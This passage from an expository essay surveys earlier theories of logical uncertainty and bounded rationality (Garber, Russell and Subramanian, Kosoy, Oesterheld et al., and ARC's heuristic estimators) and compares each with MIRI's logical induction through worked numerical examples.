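To make room for such discoveries, Garber proposed treating Bayesian reasoning as a "hand-held calculator" rather than a robot that knows all of science. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, and the calculator treats each one as a single unit with no internal structure. One of these sentences can be "h entails e", and because it is treated as a single unit, coherence doesn't force its probability to be 0 or 1. To make it behave like an entailment, Garber added one rule that gives probability 0 to the case where h and "h entails e" are true but e is false.

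In his numerical example, the scientist is certain of e and divides her probability among four cases:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At first h has a probability of 0.4. When she proves that h entails e, she drops the right-hand column and divides the remaining entries by their sum, 0.4, so the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Garber proved that, apart from some trivial cases, there are numbers that produce such a rise for any initial probabilities of h and of the entailment strictly between 0 and 1.

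With other numbers, the discovery would lower the probability of h. It raises the probability only if the scientist thinks the entailment is more likely when h is true (75% in the example) than when h is false (about 17%). Garber admitted that he couldn't give an illuminating account of when a scientist ought to think this.

Garber rejected Good's approach. As he read it, a reasoner who discovers that h entails e should set P(e | h) to 1 and then restore coherence as well as it can. But this rule doesn't determine whether P(h) should go up or down. In Einstein's case it has no effect, because e was already certain, so P(e | h) was already 1. Garber was also unhappy with Hacking's proposal to make coherence depend on what a person knows, because it brings in the disputed notion of knowledge and leaves little mathematical structure.

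Garber's calculator must still recognise every sentence that is true because of the words "and", "or" and "not" alone. With twenty basic sentences, this can mean checking about a million combinations of true and false. The calculator's language also can't state that one entailment entails another, so it can't express uncertainty about how claims about logic are logically related.

### What was left for MIRI to add

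Claim 3 requires only that the method put logical uncertainty on MIRI's list, and the earlier literature doesn't contradict that. But the literature does rule out the stronger claim that unbounded analysis revealed a problem that people concerned with practical limits would have missed. Good reached the problem by considering chess machines with limited time, and Garber reached it by considering an episode in physics.

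The earlier writers explained how someone can be uncertain about a theorem without contradicting herself, but they gave no general rule for how uncertain to be. Garber's model would allow a probability of 0.04 for an entailment just as it would allow 0.4. MIRI's logical induction does constrain these probabilities, at least eventually, and it covers sentences about its own prices, which Garber's language excludes. Someone trying to build a better chess machine seems unlikely to have found either result, since the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. But logical induction does not answer Good's question of when to stop thinking.

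### The best program for a given machine

Unbounded analysis also had precursors. Russell and Subramanian recall that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted researchers to work out what a machine could do in principle before asking what it could do in practice. They thought he was probably right for the early years. As a result, the field devoted itself to what they call calculative rationality, which means eventually giving the answer that would have been right when the deliberation began. Shannon's exhaustive chess procedure has this property, and they remark that such a program will find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

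They suspected that these designs are poor starting points for machines with real limits, though they called this belief "unproven". Their alternative is bounded optimality. A machine M can run only certain programs, which form the set L. Let V(l, M, E) be how well program l performs when M runs it in environment E, where time passes while the program computes. A bounded-optimal program is one in L with the highest V(l, M, E). Judging whole programs removes the regress in Good's definition, because V already accounts for any time a program spends deciding whether to think.

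Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with an automated mail-sorting facility. In a simplified version, suppose a letter passes every second. One program reads an address in half a second and is right 90% of the time. Another takes two seconds and is right 99% of the time, but it misses every other letter, so it sorts only 49.5% of all letters correctly. If these are the only two programs, the faster one is bounded-optimal. If a letter passes every two seconds instead, the slower one has time to read every letter and is bounded-optimal.

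This guarantee holds for the actual machine at the belt's given speed, not just in the limit. Logical induction has no comparable guarantee for any particular day.

Starting from a limited reasoner can also change the answer to a problem. In game theory, two unlimited players who know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play defect in all of them. Each will defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, so there is nothing to gain from cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. But Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that if both players are machines with limited memory, an equilibrium exists in which they mostly cooperate, provided their number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Approximating the solution to the unlimited game would miss this cooperation.

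This theory limits the agent but not its designer. The designer has to know the environment and find the best program for it, and even a machine with room for only 100 bits of program has about 10³⁰ candidates. Russell and Subramanian found an efficient way to do this for one simple class of machines. For more complicated systems they used a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine on all sufficiently large problems. The constant factor can be any size.

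If a constant-factor slowdown is acceptable, one can handle an unknown deadline by running a program with a limit of one second, then two, then four, and so on, and returning the latest finished answer when time runs out. If time runs out after 100 seconds, the last finished run had 32 seconds. The last finished run always has more than a quarter of the total time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for the loss.

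Bounded optimality avoids logical uncertainty more than it explains it. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at ...". If the environment consists of a single bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, the best program is one that already stores the right digit, which doesn't help a designer who doesn't know the digit. An account of sensible guessing has to cover more questions than a program could memorise the answers to.

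### The number on a licence plate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) provides such a range. Kosoy had a MIRI address at the time, and Alexander Appel joined as co-author of a later version, so this approach developed alongside logical induction rather than in opposition to it.

Kosoy's opening example is a car with the licence plate 7614829. A friend, who is plainly guessing, says that the number is composite and offers odds of ten to one. Factoring it in one's head is too hard, but a rough estimate is possible:

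1. By the prime number theorem, about one number in ln N is prime near a large number N. Here that is about 6%.
2. The number is odd, which doubles the chance.
3. It isn't divisible by 3, which multiplies the chance by 3/2.
4. It isn't divisible by 5, which multiplies it by 5/4.

The result is about 22%. At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the bettor was right to accept. He loses because the number turns out to be 271 × 28,099.

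Kosoy's theory starts from a set of questions with definite answers and, for each size k, a probability distribution over the questions that might come up. Kosoy chose not to assign probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic because nobody knows when, or whether, bets on some of them could be settled. For example, a bet on whether any odd perfect number exists might never be settled, whereas a bet on whether 7614829 is prime can pay out within a time that both sides know in advance.

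Let a(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P, which must run in polynomial time, is optimal if for every other polynomial-time estimator Q

E[(P(x) − a(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − a(x))²] + ε(k)

where E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. P may be wrong about many questions, but no fast rival is noticeably more accurate.

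Cryptography provides an example. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. If such functions exist, which nobody has proved, one can construct yes-or-no questions about their inputs that no fast algorithm answers noticeably better than a coin toss. The optimal estimator outputs 1/2 every time, for an average squared error of 1/4, and no fast method can do appreciably better. *ARCHES* criticizes logical induction for giving no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can achieve, and Kosoy's definition gives a bound of this kind.

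Optimal estimators also behave much like probabilities. Under some conditions, among the questions to which an optimal estimator assigns between 70% and 80%, the share whose answer is yes eventually lies between 70% and 80%. If two events can't both happen, their estimates add up to an estimate that one of them happens. Kosoy also proved a corresponding rule for conditional probabilities, and showed that multiplying the estimates for two questions that are independent in a suitable sense gives an estimate that both answers are yes.

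Kosoy proves that every such problem has an optimal estimator, under a looser standard for ε, if the estimator may receive advice. Advice is a short hint that depends on the size of the question but not on the question itself. In the proof, the hint is the most accurate program of limited length and running time. Kosoy calls this construction "rather trivial", and it doesn't require anyone to be able to compute the hint. Researchers with an unlimited computer would find the hint by trying every program, so the theory still assumes the result of unlimited computation, in the form of the hint.

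The estimator in the other existence theorem is closer to something one could run. The theorem applies when a fast program can generate random questions together with good estimates of their answers. For example, a program can multiply two large random primes and record the smaller one, which may be very hard to find from the product alone. The estimator collects l⁴ such samples, tests every program up to l bits long on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error. If l is 20, each program is shorter than three typed characters, but testing about two million of them on 160,000 samples takes more than 300 billion runs.

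Kosoy's guarantee, like MIRI's, is asymptotic. An estimator that gave absurd answers for every number with fewer than 10⁵⁰ digits, but good answers for longer numbers, would still be optimal. We therefore can't use the definition to judge whether 22% was a good estimate for a seven-digit licence plate.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Logical inductors and Kosoy's estimators produce probabilities, but an agent also has to act, and it usually sees only the results of the actions it takes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from an agent in that position. Like MIRI's work, it drops the assumption of logical omniscience partly because that assumption leads to contradictions when an agent's environment contains descriptions of the agent.

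The agent in this theory faces an endless series of decisions. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each decision and predicts the reward for choosing it. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and it must follow those that predict high rewards and whose recommendations yield at least the predicted rewards.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a distant digit of pi is even. Each ticket uses a new digit, and no efficient method can predict the digits. One hypothesis recommends every ticket and promises $1, but it fails about half its tests. Another recommends every ticket and promises 49 cents, slightly less than the tickets pay on average in the long run. The agent must therefore eventually earn about as much as it would by taking the tickets, even though it never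 computes a digit in advance.

The requirement to test hypotheses also helps prevent the mistake of the agent that took a five-dollar bill because it had proved that taking the ten would earn it nothing. If the agent faces this choice repeatedly, some hypothesis will be that it should take the ten and will get $10. The agent has to test that hypothesis by taking the ten, and it gets the $10.

An agent can test a hypothesis infinitely often and still test it very rarely. If it tests the hypothesis on decisions 1, 10, 100 and so on, it has run only seven tests after a million decisions, and its choices in the meantime may be arbitrarily bad. Tests can also be dangerous, because some mistakes leave the agent no later decisions in which to use what it learned. Because the agent has to be able to run every hypothesis in an infinite class, it needs more computing power than any fixed limit that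 the class contains. A logical inductor likewise needs more computing power than its traders.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies these agents can converge to when they play one another. A folk theorem typically shows that a wide range of outcomes is stable, including any that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. These agents avoid the contradictions of perfect mutual prediction, but their rationality alone doesn't determine how they will play.

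### Estimates that depend on arguments

The licence-plate calculation combined several facts about a number as if they were otherwise unrelated. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds a theory on this approach. The presumption is that two quantities are independent unless someone gives an argument that they are not. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated it in essentially this form in 2012. By 2022, Christiano, who had reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy, was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group.

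A heuristic estimator, G, takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | π). The arguments need not be proofs, and a later argument can overturn an estimate based on an earlier one. Christiano and colleagues distinguish heuristic estimation from running experiments or taking random samples, because the estimate comes from reasoning about how the expression is built.

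They suggest Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs, as a simple place to study such estimators. For example, a circuit might take three random inputs x, y and z and check whether "x or y" and "x or z" are both true. Each statement is true 3/4 of the time, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 9/16, or about 56%. Someone then points out that both statements contain x. When x is true, which is half the time, both statements are true. When x is false, both are true only if y and z are, which happens a quarter of the time. The new estimate is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, or 62.5%, which is exact in this small case.

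Correct arguments can mislead an estimator. Suppose Y is the sum of a hundred terms, each either 1 or −1, and the estimator begins by valuing each at 0. Somebody then supplies correct calculations for ten terms that equal 1 and leaves out the rest. The estimate rises to 10, although the true total is −80 if all the others equal −1. Christiano and colleagues proposed conditions that a good estimator should meet, but they did not prove that any estimator meets them. Their main open problem was whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

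*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In its simplest form this is

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

If the estimator outputs 10 but estimates from the same arguments that the true value is 2 higher, it should have output 12. A logical inductor meets a similar condition in the limit. The 2024 work also considers requiring the average error to be zero over a distribution of expressions, and finds obstacles to this in two test problems.

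The programme is based on a no-coincidence principle, the hope that every mathematical fact has some adequate heuristic explanation. In 2025 ARC stated a version of it for reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each output has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so one would expect about a thousand matches. A circuit with no matches would be an astonishing coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. ARC conjectured that a fast checker could accept a short explanation for every circuit with no matches, while accepting no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. "Fast" and "short" again mean polynomial in the size of the circuit.

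Later that year ARC adopted the goal of estimating a neural network's average output from the network's structure, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. If a network answers yes half the time, a hundred random runs typically give a figure within about five percentage points of the true one. An estimate from structure that uses as much computing as those runs would have to be at least that accurate. Unlike most of the other theories, this goal sets a standard that someone can check with a finite amount of computing.

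Heuristic estimators take arguments as inputs and don't account for the time needed to find them, however long that is. The helpful argument is obvious for the circuit with three inputs, but for a large network, finding it could be most of the work.

### Judging a single estimate

Ryan Williams's 70% probability for the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a hard case for all of these theories. Garber's and Hacking's theories permit it, but they would also have permitted 7%. A bounded-optimal program for betting on that one question would have bet against the hypothesis, but Williams had no way to find that program in 2018, so he can't be faulted for not matching it. Kosoy's theory needs a distribution of similar questions, and it sets aside questions like this one, whose answers may take an unknown time to arrive. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues needs repeated decisions with rewards, but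 a bet made when the hypothesis was new would have paid out only once, after twenty-seven years.

A heuristic estimator is at least meant for single questions, and it would be used to judge the 70% against the arguments that Williams had. But people also counted the failed search for a faster algorithm in the hypothesis's favour, and that failure is evidence about researchers and how hard they had looked. An estimator that works only from the structure of a mathematical expression cannot use such evidence, so a full account of the 70% would have to combine logical uncertainty with ordinary learning from experience.
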